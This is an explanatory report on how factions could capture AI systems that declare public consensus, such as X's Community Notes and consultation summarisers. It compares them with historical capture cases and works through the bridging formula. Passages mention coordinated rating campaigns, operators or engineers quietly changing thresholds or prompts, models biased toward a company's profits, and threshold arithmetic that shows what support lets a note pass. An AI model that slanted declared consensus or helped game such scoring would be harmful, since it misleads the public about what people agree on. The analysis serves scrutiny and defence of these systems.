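# How AI systems that declare public consensus can be captured

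## What it means for an AI system to declare public consensus

A consensus system is an AI system whose output people take as a statement of what a public agrees on. The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections, and an algorithm selects which ones everyone else sees. A language model does a related job when it condenses thousands of consultation responses into a few pages for a minister, as does a chatbot when someone asks it what most people think about a dispute. A faction that gained lasting control of such a system could decide whose agreement counts while the output still looked neutral.

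X launched Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, in January 2021. Contributors need six months of activity on the site, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). They rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or unhelpful. X publishes a note only if contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, so a majority of "helpful" ratings is not enough.

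The Columbia Journalism Review followed one note that met this bar. A contributor proposed the note on the day the post went up, and it was rated "helpful" about three hours later. The account that had written the post, Shadow of Ezra, then asked the roughly 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to vote the note down. About a day later, the note lost its status and went back to "needs more ratings". Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel or another one. The subscribers may not have caused the reversal, since a note can also lose its status as ordinary ratings come in.

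The subscribers could have changed that result if enough of them had held rater accounts and the algorithm had classified them as a varied group. Engineers at X, or whoever directs them, could have changed it by moving the threshold. X publishes the code and the data, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but they have no say in future changes to the code.

### Five things called consensus

The residents of a hypothetical city are arguing over an old bridge. Sixty per cent of them live on the north bank and forty per cent on the south bank, and the two groups usually vote against each other.

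In a poll on whether to close the bridge to cars, 95 per cent of people on the north bank and 10 per cent on the south bank say yes. That is 61 per cent of the city, which makes closure a majority opinion. In the same poll, 55 per cent on each bank say yes to running more buses over the river. The buses have less support overall, but they have agreement across camps. Bridging means ranking statements by their support among people who usually disagree, so it puts the buses first.

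The council then picks sixty residents by lot and gives them two weekends with engineers, shopkeepers and bus drivers. Most of them end up in favour of closing the bridge only on Sundays, an option the poll never offered. This is agreement reached by deliberation. It reflects what people think after hearing the evidence and each other, which may differ from what they would have told a pollster beforehand. Meanwhile, nearly every engineer who has inspected the bridge agrees that it can carry cars safely for another twenty years. Expert agreement of this kind settles a factual question that people on both banks had been guessing about, but it doesn't settle whether the bridge should close.

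Then a resident asks a chatbot what the city thinks, and it answers that residents broadly agree on having less traffic on the bridge. The chatbot generated that statement, and nobody voted on it. It is loosely compatible with the poll and the panel, but it leaves out that residents on one bank reject the closure by nine to one.

Community Notes measures agreement across camps, but only among people who signed up to rate notes, and it asks them whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) points out that X also does not clearly define what counts as enough diversity among raters. Readers who see a note under a post may well mistake it for the view of the majority or of experts.

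### Legitimacy and capture

Legitimacy is the standing that gives people reason to accept a body's verdicts, including verdicts they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which people do accept a body's authority, from a normative sense, in which they have good grounds to. Philosophers also dispute whether a fair procedure is enough or the decisions have to be good as well. Bridging is a claim about procedure, so someone who thinks quality matters too will want to know how often the published notes are right. Some of the literature ties legitimacy to the justification of coercion, which doesn't fit a note under a post, since readers are free to ignore it. When a body is captured, it keeps its descriptive legitimacy but loses the normative kind, because people go on trusting it after they no longer have good grounds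 to.

The idea of capture comes from the study of economic regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and have it run mainly for their own benefit. He thought a well-informed public vote would reject most such favours, but voting on every specific issue would demand far too much of voters. They leave these matters to representatives with wide discretion, whom a small group with a lot at stake can influence. For example, he cites rules from the early 1930s in Texas and Louisiana that allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

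Stigler also proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry by new rivals. By analogy, the equivalent in a consensus system would be control over who may rate, but his evidence is about airlines, banks and lorries.

The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe. Later writers used it constantly, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think they used it much too freely. Stigler had advised scholars to read a rule's purpose off its effects: find out who gains, and you know whom the rule was for. But almost any rule leaves somebody better off, so the method never fails to find a culprit. Carpenter and Moss are just as hard on a favourite piece of historical evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway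 president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. What it proves is that one interested man expected capture. (It is also a good account of why a captured body is worth more to its captors alive, with its reputation intact, than abolished.)

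Their own test has three parts. Anyone alleging capture has to:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards a special interest;
- show that the special interest intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this bar will miss some real cases, but they think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, but it helps less than it should. The distinction matters for consensus systems because people's first reaction to discovering manipulation is to call for scrapping the system, which weak capture does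 not justify.

Here, capture means that a faction gains lasting control over a body or system meant to serve everyone, while that body or system still appears neutral. The faction could be an industry, but also a political party, a government, or the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system and can change its rules, prompts or staff.

The note that Shadow of Ezra attacked can illustrate how much the test rules out. If the first raters had misread a source and approved a false note, that would have been an error. If X's contributors leaned to one side, so that falsehoods from that side tended to escape correction, that would be bias, even if nobody had planned it. If the channel had published a rebuttal that changed raters' minds, that would have been ordinary influence, which any open system has to allow. The channel instead organised ratings, which shows both intent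 and action, so this was an attempt at manipulation. It falls short of capture because its effect is unproven, a couple of dozen such appeals do not amount to lasting control, and a critic would still have to argue that the note deserved to stay up.

Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, uses "capture" in a different sense. He warns of "epistemic capture", in which AI shapes the opinions it is supposed to reflect. If the bridge city's residents had formed their views by asking the chatbot, its report of those views would partly repeat what it had told them. This could happen without any faction being involved, but a faction that controlled the chatbot would also benefit from the effect.

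### The parts a faction could take

Institutions take in demands from the public, process them and report back. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses this three-stage loop to classify the ways AI can damage democratic government. A finer division is more useful for studying capture, because different people control different parts of each stage. The table compares Community Notes with a public consultation that uses a summariser, a language model that turns many people's statements into one text.

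| Part | Community Notes | Consultation with a summariser | What a faction would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Users who sign up to rate | People and groups who respond | Enough accounts or responses to pass for a public |
| Who writes the statements | Volunteers and AI bots | Officials set questions, respondents answer | A say in which claims anyone can agree with |
| How agreement is scored | A bridging algorithm | A count of themes or positions | A different line between agreement and its absence |
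| How it is summarised | The note appears, or does not | The model writes a short text | Control of the wording and the omissions |
| Who controls the rules | X | A department and its suppliers | The code, the prompts or the staff |
| What the verdict is used for | A correction under a post | Grounds for a policy | A decision that cites the public's agreement |

Securing one part of a consensus system does little to secure the next. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public-comment process with identity checks strong enough to keep out most fake participants. Officials there have long treated a fluent, well-organized comment as a sign that the sender cared about the issue and knew something about it. Once everyone drafts with AI, the quality of the writing no longer shows either, and officials misread the public even if every comment comes from a real person. The researchers also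 warn that, at the level of the rules, governments buying frontier models shift some authority over values from elected officials to the developers. Neither problem is capture by itself, but both create an opportunity for it.

### What is running now

X's programme is the largest for which outsiders have good data. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that it has more than a million contributors, but the trade publication Indicator found that only 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote a note in a typical month of 2024. Indicator (2025) reported that the number of notes was 26 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. By Indicator's count, eight AI bots now write half of the notes.

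Most notes never appear. DDIA counted 82,800 published notes in English between January 2021 and March 2025, or 7.1 per cent of those submitted. In Spanish, the share was 4.7 per cent. Notes published in 2025 took 14 days on average to appear, down from more than 100 in 2022, according to Fortune (2025). The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which found that X's notes had missed 93.1 per cent of the false claims it examined about the American midterm elections of November 2026. When no note appears, a reader cannot tell whether the cause is honest disagreement, a shortage of raters or somebody's campaign.

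Mantzarlis (2026) points out in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that those midterms were also the first nationwide vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes. Meta explains on its *Helpful Community Notes* page that notes go up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when contributors who normally disagree find them helpful. The company has begun tests in sixteen Latin American countries and expects to replace fact-checkers there too if the tests go well, according to its *Community Notes* announcement. TikTok and Google have similar programmes. Consultation summarisers and chatbots are a looser kind of consensus system, in which no rater has to approve the text before somebody relies on it.

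### The case for building more, and its authors' second thoughts

These systems appeal partly because of dissatisfaction with professional fact-checking. American conservatives had long accused fact-checkers of liberal bias, and requiring every correction to have support from people who usually disagree directly addresses that complaint. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, held in its *Community Notes* opinion that notes could improve both free expression and the quality of discussion, given enough scale, speed and protection against manipulation. It also worried that coordinated disinformation networks would abuse them.

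The most ambitious version is "community notes for everything", proposed in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. It would be a layer in the web browser that puts a small card of context beside a doubtful claim on any site. AI systems would write the cards. Classifiers would predict which cards a large consensus of readers would find helpful, and readers' actual reactions would be used to check the predictions. Forethought roughly estimates that a tweet would take 1,000 tokens of model output, costing one to ten cents, which is very little for a post with thousands of readers. It expects the harder problems to be social: getting people to adopt the tool and to trust good versions rather than distorted ones.

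The hope is that these systems would make public figures more honest as well as correct individual readers. In what Forethought calls a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is common and goes unpunished, so liars benefit from it. If public figures knew that a misleading claim would appear with a correction everywhere, honesty could serve them better than lying, and manipulating opinion to gain power would get harder.

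X waits for people to rate, whereas Forethought's cards could go live on a forecast of how people would rate. This would be faster, but for at least the first hours the declared consensus would be a machine's prediction that people from different camps would agree. Whoever trains the classifier would then hold the power to determine what counts as consensus, which X's raters now share. There will also be pressure to rely on the forecast. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* notes that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive as the development of such tools becomes automated.

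The 2025 proposal left the risks for a later article. Forethought later described several that are similar to the ones this report covers. People may come to trust an early, imperfect tool so much that better ones cannot replace it. They may adopt a tool that does not track the truth and be unable to tell. Hostile actors may sabotage tools that work, or bias the models people talk to. It could be much easier to influence many AI systems at once than to influence many people or organisations.

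Forethought adds that much of this can happen without anyone planning it. A company might train a model on something like its own profits without admitting to itself how that affects the answers. This would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because there is no intent. It should be called bias until someone at the company notices the slant and decides to keep it.

How far capture could go depends on what resists it. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI could do more than anything before it to improve how people reason together, but that this will not happen by default. Forethought expects early conditions to compound, because people with good tools are better at recognising good tools and because models train on what earlier models wrote. Keeping a public misinformed used to require willing accomplices, and fewer people would help as the distortion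 grew worse. Automated labour removes much of that limit.

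## How bodies that declare consensus have been captured before

People relied on academies, expert panels, journals and encyclopaedias to learn what informed opinion was long before software did any of this work. Factions have taken over several such bodies, and the takeovers differed a good deal in speed and in how much they harmed people who objected. The cases below are real, but applying them to AI systems is an analogy that does not hold everywhere.

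### Soviet genetics, 1948

Trofim Lysenko was an agronomist who rejected the idea of genes and believed that plants pass on traits they pick up from their surroundings. He had led the Soviet agricultural academy since 1938 without settling the dispute, and geneticists still held university posts after the war. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official in charge of science, criticised Lysenko in a lecture. Lysenko complained to Stalin, who took his side.

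The takeover then took only a few weeks. In July the government appointed 35 new members to the academy without an election, most of them Lysenko's supporters. The academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August to discuss Lysenko's report on the state of biology, which Stalin had edited by hand. The historian Kirill Rossianov, who studied the edits in *Editing Nature* (1993), found that Stalin had toned the report down. Stalin removed most of the references to "bourgeois" biology and mocked a claim that all science has a class character by writing a note beside it asking about mathematics. The edits made the published text sound more scientific than Lysenko's draft.

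For a week, dozens of speakers praised the report and a handful of geneticists disputed it. On the last day, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved the report. Three of his opponents recanted at that session. There was no new experimental evidence, but anyone who kept defending genetics was now defying the Party.

Within weeks the ministry of higher education ordered universities to dismiss geneticists and rewrite their courses. The usual estimate is that about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or worse. Iosif Rapoport, who had defended genetics at the session and would not recant, lost his job and his Party membership and spent years working in geology. Everyone at the session also knew that the secret police had arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, in 1940 and that he had died in prison.

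Stalin's death in 1953 did not end Lysenko's hold on Soviet biology. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, and he gave up the presidency of the agricultural academy the next year, but Khrushchev protected him and he later got it back. Lysenko did not control the Academy of Sciences, which elected its members by secret ballot. In June 1964 it rejected one of his allies after the physicist Andrei Sakharov spoke against the candidate. The state needed physicists for nuclear weapons, so they could object at less risk than biologists. Khrushchev lost power that October, and Lysenko lost his institute early in 1965. Lysenko's control of the agricultural academy was strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because Soviet biology would have done better without the academy.

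### The EPA's rule on grant holders

A government can also change what a panel concludes by changing who may sit on it. On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone holding one of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that the money compromised their independence. The rule took effect at once, and members with grants had to give up either the grant or the seat.

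Pruitt did not have to dismiss anyone for their views, because his rule banned scientists who held EPA grants. The EPA funds scientists because they know about pollution, so the ban fell mostly on university experts. The rule did not ban people whom regulated industries employed or funded.

In February 2020 a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the rule change, and in April an appeals court in Washington reached a similar result in a separate case. The rulings led the agency to drop the rule that summer, after it had shaped appointments for more than two and a half years.

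In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's new head of the EPA, dismissed everyone on the agency's two main science panels, more than forty people, and said he was restoring scientific integrity. In January 2025 the incoming administration dismissed everyone on both panels again, and it too said it was reversing its predecessor's politicisation.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and federal law makes insurers cover those vaccines at no cost to patients. Medicaid, some veterans' benefits and a programme of free vaccines for children also depend on its recommendations. *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, which covers the committee's first fifty years, describes open meetings and rigorous screening of members for conflicts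 of interest.

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. In a newspaper article that his department, HHS, has republished, he cited a congressional investigation from 2000 which found that the committee barely enforced its conflict-of-interest rules. He wrote that four of the eight members who voted on a rotavirus vaccine in 1997 had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines, and that the vaccine was later withdrawn because of severe side effects. He called the committee a rubber stamp that had never recommended against a vaccine. He also gave a reason unrelated to the committee's conduct, which was that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. HHS's announcement (2025) added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, in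 an effort to "lock in public health ideology".

So Kennedy claimed to be undoing two earlier captures, one by industry and one by the previous government. The evidence for capture by industry is old. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted in *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* that his statement detailed no conflicts among the members he was removing. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, reviewed disclosures for 99 voting meetings and found that the average share of members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8 per cent in 2000 to 5.0 per cent in 2024. Most of the conflicts were research grants. Conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares, had stayed below 1 per cent since 2016.

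In the article, Kennedy also wrote that 97 per cent of conflict-of-interest forms had omissions, but Kanter and colleagues quote him as saying that 97 per cent of the committee's members had conflicts. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces the number to a 2009 audit of forms filed in 2007 across all of the CDC's advisory bodies. An omission on a form is not itself a conflict of interest, and almost none of this concerns the people who sat on the committee in 2025.

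The disclosure data record only what members reported, so they could understate conflicts. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* explains that they may instead overstate conflicts on ACIP, because members sometimes listed ties that did not count as conflicts. Kennedy also makes a subtler argument in his article, which no count of disclosures could settle. He wrote that most members probably meant well but worked inside a system of incentives and assumptions that favoured industry. This could be true, but he names no finding that would show it to be false, a weakness that Carpenter and Moss found in many accusations of capture.

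His complaint that ACIP was a rubber stamp is easier to check. The Food and Drug Administration, advised by its own panel, decides whether a vaccine may be sold. ACIP then advises on who should get it and when, so a record without outright rejections is roughly what one would expect. ACIP did sometimes hold back. It declined to recommend the HPV vaccine routinely for adults aged 27 to 45, because the benefit varied between individuals and the cost was high.

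Kennedy named his first replacements two days after the removals. In an editorial that ABC News (2025) reported, the seventeen former members said he had stripped the vaccine programme of institutional knowledge and continuity. Kennedy then stopped members of outside medical organisations from taking part in the committee's working groups, calling those organisations "special interest groups". On the day the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, he publicly warned that recommendations that differed from the CDC's list had no protection from liability. Some dissent remained possible inside the new committee, where three of the eleven members voting on hepatitis B in December 2025 opposed the change.

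The new committee voted that June to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines from routine use to a decision between patient and doctor. In December it did much the same for the hepatitis B dose given at birth to babies whose mothers had tested negative. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting head made the largest change without the committee, cutting the number of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven and citing practice in countries such as Denmark, Germany and Japan. Robert Malone, one of the new members, had written in December that ACIP would need to vote at its next meeting to bring the free-vaccine programme into line with the new schedule, so he expected the experts to agree after the decision had been made.

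Several medical organisations had sued, and on 16 March federal district judge Murphy (2026) ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that they were likely to win. The law requires advisory committees to be "fairly balanced", but even on the most generous reading, only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Choosing members had once taken about two years, while Kennedy's staff had taken less than four months, even counting from the day he took office. Murphy suspended thirteen appointments, every vote the new committee had taken, and the January schedule. The government's lawyer had argued that no court could review the schedule, even if the CDC encouraged people to catch measles. Murphy did not rule on whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence, and he accepted that balancing a committee is the agency's job in the first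 instance.

Kennedy's allies thought someone else had usurped power. Newsday quoted Mark Gorton, who runs an institute aligned with Kennedy, as saying that ACIP's members had been "incredibly corrupt" for years and no judge had stepped in. Malone called for Murphy's impeachment.

The government has appealed against only the block on the thirteen appointees, not the ruling on the votes and the schedule. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the appeals court's chief judge said that Murphy had not explained why the law authorised that block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since the March ruling. A new charter in June narrowed its role in recommending vaccines, and CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about how Kennedy might use it. Roll Call's *Kennedy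 looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that in August he was also recruiting for a second vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024.

IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) describes the situation in November. Its publisher is one of the organisations that sued. Medical societies have issued their own recommendations, but a past president of one society called these a "Band-Aid". Questions about measles doses during the current outbreak and about updated respiratory vaccines remain unanswered. HHS is taking nominations for new ACIP members until 31 December.

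Kennedy certainly meant to gain control, and the recommendations changed, but the court froze his control after about nine months, so "attempted capture" is the safer description for now. A supporter would say this isn't capture at all, because Kennedy serves an elected president, elections are meant to change health policy, and a minister's programme is not a special interest. That defends the January memo better than it defends the committee. A minister who wants fewer routine vaccines can argue for that in his own name and take the blame. Filling an expert panel with people who mostly lack the expertise, and then presenting its votes as science, relies on a reputation the panel earned under different members.

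### The Lancet letter

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a statement by 27 scientists in support of colleagues in China. The signatories wrote that they stood together to "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" suggesting that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests.

One of the signatories, Peter Daszak, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that had passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions. Later that year the campaign group US Right to Know published emails, obtained under freedom-of-information law, showing that Daszak had drafted the statement and gathered signatures in about two weeks. He had also written that it should not be identifiable as coming from any one organisation or person. The 27 signatures looked to readers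 like 27 separate judgements, but Daszak had chosen the wording and had an interest in the answer.

This case is relevant because Daszak needed only a draft, a contact list and a page in a prestigious journal, not power over appointments or careers. Nobody took over the journal, though, and a single letter is not lasting control. The letter grouped people who asked about a laboratory accident with conspiracy theorists, so dissenters risked their reputations. It is hard to say how much silence this caused. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who pressed for an investigation, said in 2021 that scientists had also been afraid of being associated with Donald Trump, who had taken up the laboratory theory.

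In May 2021 eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory origin and a spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. In June *The Lancet* published an addendum that disclosed Daszak's interests at much greater length. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization judged that most of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory origin without data that China had not shared. The signatories may have been right about the virus, but they had presented an open question as closed.

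### Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers settle disputes by discussion, and each language edition elects administrators who can block users, delete pages and lock articles against editing. A report published in 2021 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, concluded that a group of administrators and editors had de facto control of the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and deliberately distorted articles. They favoured a radical nationalist account of history and played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascists who ruled Croatia during the Second World War, including those at the Jasenovac concentration camp.

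The group's members applied Wikipedia's existing rules selectively and did not need to change any of them. They blocked objectors as troublemakers and protected their own articles from correction. Each block removed a critic from later discussions and administrator elections, so the editors who remained agreed with the group more and more sincerely. The group also benefited from duplicate accounts. An objector lost only an account and some evenings of work, far less than Rapoport lost, but that was enough to drive people out because volunteers can simply leave.

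Croatian newspapers covered the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised pupils to use other sources. It took another seven years for anyone to remove the leading figures, largely because the Wikimedia Foundation leaves content to each community, and this community was formally governing itself. The wider Wikimedia movement and the remaining Croatian editors banned or demoted those figures in 2020 and 2021. The report attributed part of the weakness to splitting closely related languages into separate Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, which left each with a smaller and more uniform pool of editors.

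### A body that governments openly share

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deliberately includes political interests in its approval process. Scientists write its long assessment reports. Delegates from the member governments then go through each summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. The scientist authors are present and can refuse any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

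The summary can therefore include only sentences that both the authors and the governments accept. A government that wanted to add a false statement would have to persuade the authors as well as rival governments. Governments that have approved every line also find it harder to disown the result later. An independent reporting service publishes accounts of the negotiations, so people can often find out who objected to what.

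When governments must approve a summary, they can leave out true findings. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates working on the summary about cutting emissions removed figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, because some governments feared the consequences for climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had also removed about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The longer report kept the material, but few ministers read it. Summaries approved this way seldom contain false statements, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell which findings are missing.

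The IPCC's process resembles the bridging used in X's Community Notes more than it resembles the other cases. Both publish only what opposing sides accept, and both fail mostly by leaving things out. However, IPCC authors can veto text based on the evidence, while no one in X's system has the job of rejecting a note that both sides like but the facts contradict.

### Telling repair from capture

Kennedy, Pruitt, Regan and the administration that cleared the EPA's panels in 2025 all said they were rescuing a body from someone else's control. Lysenko, too, presented himself as defending honest farm science against an entrenched clique. Anyone can make this claim, and it is sometimes true, so telling true claims from false ones requires a test other than the speaker's sincerity.

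One test is whether the reformer identifies a fault in the present body that others can check. The Wikimedia report documented particular articles, blocks and accounts. Kennedy relied on a vote from 1997 and an audit from 2009. Another test is whether the remedy is about as large as the fault. Around 5 per cent of members reported a conflict at a typical meeting, so excluding them from the relevant votes would have dealt with most of the stated problem. Removing all seventeen members dealt with the other problem, the lack of a majority before 2028.

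The new rule should also bind the reformer's friends. Pruitt's did not, because it treated public research money as corrupting but did not restrict industry money. A reformer who opens nominations, publishes the criteria and lets others screen the candidates gives up some control over who the replacements are, which someone intent on capture has little reason to do. Regan removed whole panels, which counts against him, but he invited applications and let the dismissed members apply again. HHS's present call for nominations would count in Kennedy's favour if independent people chose the members.

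All of these tests concern procedure, and procedure can mislead when a faction has controlled a body for long enough. By 1964 Lysenko's supporters held the posts from which any orderly reform of Soviet biology would have had to come, and they were unlikely to vote themselves out. Some outside check is needed, such as whether crops grow as the theory predicts, or whether comparable bodies elsewhere reach similar conclusions. Kennedy's department appealed to foreign vaccine schedules, which was a fair kind of evidence. A committee of vaccine experts could have weighed it, along with why countries differ.

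### What was seized, and where software differs

| Case | Membership | Rules of evidence | The text | Administrative tools | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics, 1948 | 35 members appointed without election | Party approval outranked experiment | Stalin edited the report | Ministry orders, university courses | Mass dismissals |
| EPA panels, 2017 | Grant holders barred | Not seized | Not seized | The power to appoint | Seat or grant, not both |
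| ACIP, 2025 | All 17 replaced | Expert review bypassed for the largest change | Vaccine schedule rewritten | Charter, access to working groups | Seats lost, doctors warned about liability |
| Lancet letter, 2020 | Signatories recruited by the drafter | Not seized | Drafted by an interested party | None | Risk to reputation |
| Croatian Wikipedia, about 2011 to 2020 | Critics blocked, duplicate accounts used | Existing rules applied selectively | Articles on wartime history slanted | Blocks, deletions, page locks | Volunteer accounts only |
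| IPCC (for comparison) | Not seized | Authors keep a veto | Shared by governments and authors | Not seized | Not seized |

Croatian Wikipedia most resembles a consensus system, because the faction worked through software permissions and an appearance of community agreement. The cases that depended on people's careers resemble one least. Nobody rates notes for a living, so threats of dismissal would have little effect. But Rapoport and the seventeen vaccine advisers spoke up despite the personal consequences, with their professional reputations tied to the answer, and an anonymous rater has much less reason to do so.

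Capturing an AI system also takes fewer accomplices. Lysenko depended on ministries, rectors and editors across the country, and Kennedy had to find willing doctors whose qualifications a judge could examine one by one. An owner may need only one engineer to change an AI system's instructions, and the change may leave no minutes and no dismissed members to complain. The lawsuits over the EPA and ACIP relied on a statute about federal advisory committees that does not cover a private platform's raters, so any comparable protection for AI systems would have to come from somewhere else.

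Software is easier to defend in other respects. Anyone with X's published code and data can rerun its scoring and look for the accounts that changed a result, whereas no one can hold the 1948 session again with different members. Repair can also be faster. Soviet biology lost a generation of teachers, but an operator can restore an earlier version of a program in an afternoon if someone kept a copy and the people in charge want to restore it.

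## How algorithms score agreement between opposing groups

X adapted its scoring method from software that recommends films. That software starts with a mostly empty table of people's film ratings and predicts the missing ones. X has a similar table of raters and notes, but it uses the predictions to subtract the support a note would get because of its raters' viewpoints, then judges the note on what is left.

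### The Community Notes formula

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes themselves. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For a rater u and a note n, the model predicts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the average level of ratings across the whole system.
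- i_u is the rater's generosity. Someone who calls nearly every note helpful has a high i_u, so their approval counts for less.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. If the signs differ, it predicts a worse one.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's support that the other terms do not explain.

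X's program works out the viewpoint factors from the ratings alone, without asking raters about their politics. It starts with rough values for every rater and note, compares its predictions with the actual ratings, and adjusts the values until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Raters who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends of the scale. The table now holds about three million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), and X repeats the whole calculation every hour.

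A note normally needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear. Its viewpoint factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero. X chose these cut-offs, which do not follow from the formula.

### Two notes and a straight line

If the raters' own values are held fixed, the calculation for a single note amounts to fitting a straight line, which is easy to do by hand. Each rating is a point on a chart, with the rater's viewpoint factor on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and its height where the rater's viewpoint factor is zero is μ plus the note intercept.

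Suppose that μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and a hundred people rate a note. Ninety have a viewpoint factor of −0.5 and call the note helpful. The other ten have a factor of +0.5 and call it unhelpful. The line falls from 1 at −0.5 to 0 at +0.5, so it is 0.5 at a viewpoint factor of 0. Subtracting μ leaves a note intercept of 0.33, so the note fails even though 90 per cent of its raters called it helpful.

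A second note gets a "helpful" rating from 60 per cent of the raters on each side. The line is flat at 0.6, the note intercept is 0.43, and the note passes.

More supporters from the same camp would not help the first note. With 9,000 raters at −0.5 instead of 90, the line would still run from 1 to 0 and the intercept would still be 0.33.

The same arithmetic gives the least support a note can have from one side and still pass. If 82 per cent of one camp and 33 per cent of the other call a note helpful, the intercept is just over 0.40 and the slope is just under 0.5 in size, so the note passes. "Agreement across camps" therefore does not require a majority in each camp. A note with more support from both camps can still fail, because if everyone in one camp and half of the other call it helpful, the slope reaches 0.5.

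The real calculation also penalises large values, which keeps a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty is equivalent to giving every note about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing to its intercept. With the penalty, the second note above would score 0.39 after 100 ratings and would need about 120 to pass. A note with twenty ratings would need 75 per cent support on both sides to pass.

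The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors, so when a note's support could reflect either its quality or its slant, the model attributes most of it to slant. The penalties make false positives rarer, but they also mean that a "helpful" rating can push a borderline note back under the threshold. If a rater usually gives notes about 0.7, their "helpful" rating is only 0.3 above their norm, which is below the 0.40 that the note needs on average.

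Since November 2025, X has also run a second model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model's initial evaluation.

### Polis and the drawing of groups

Polis is an open-source platform for online consultations, best known for its part in Taiwan's debate over how to regulate Uber. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into groups.

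The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* calculates a value for each group by dividing the number of agreements plus one by the number of votes plus two, then multiplies these values to get the score. The added one and two give a group with no votes a value of one half, so that a few early votes do not swing the score too far.

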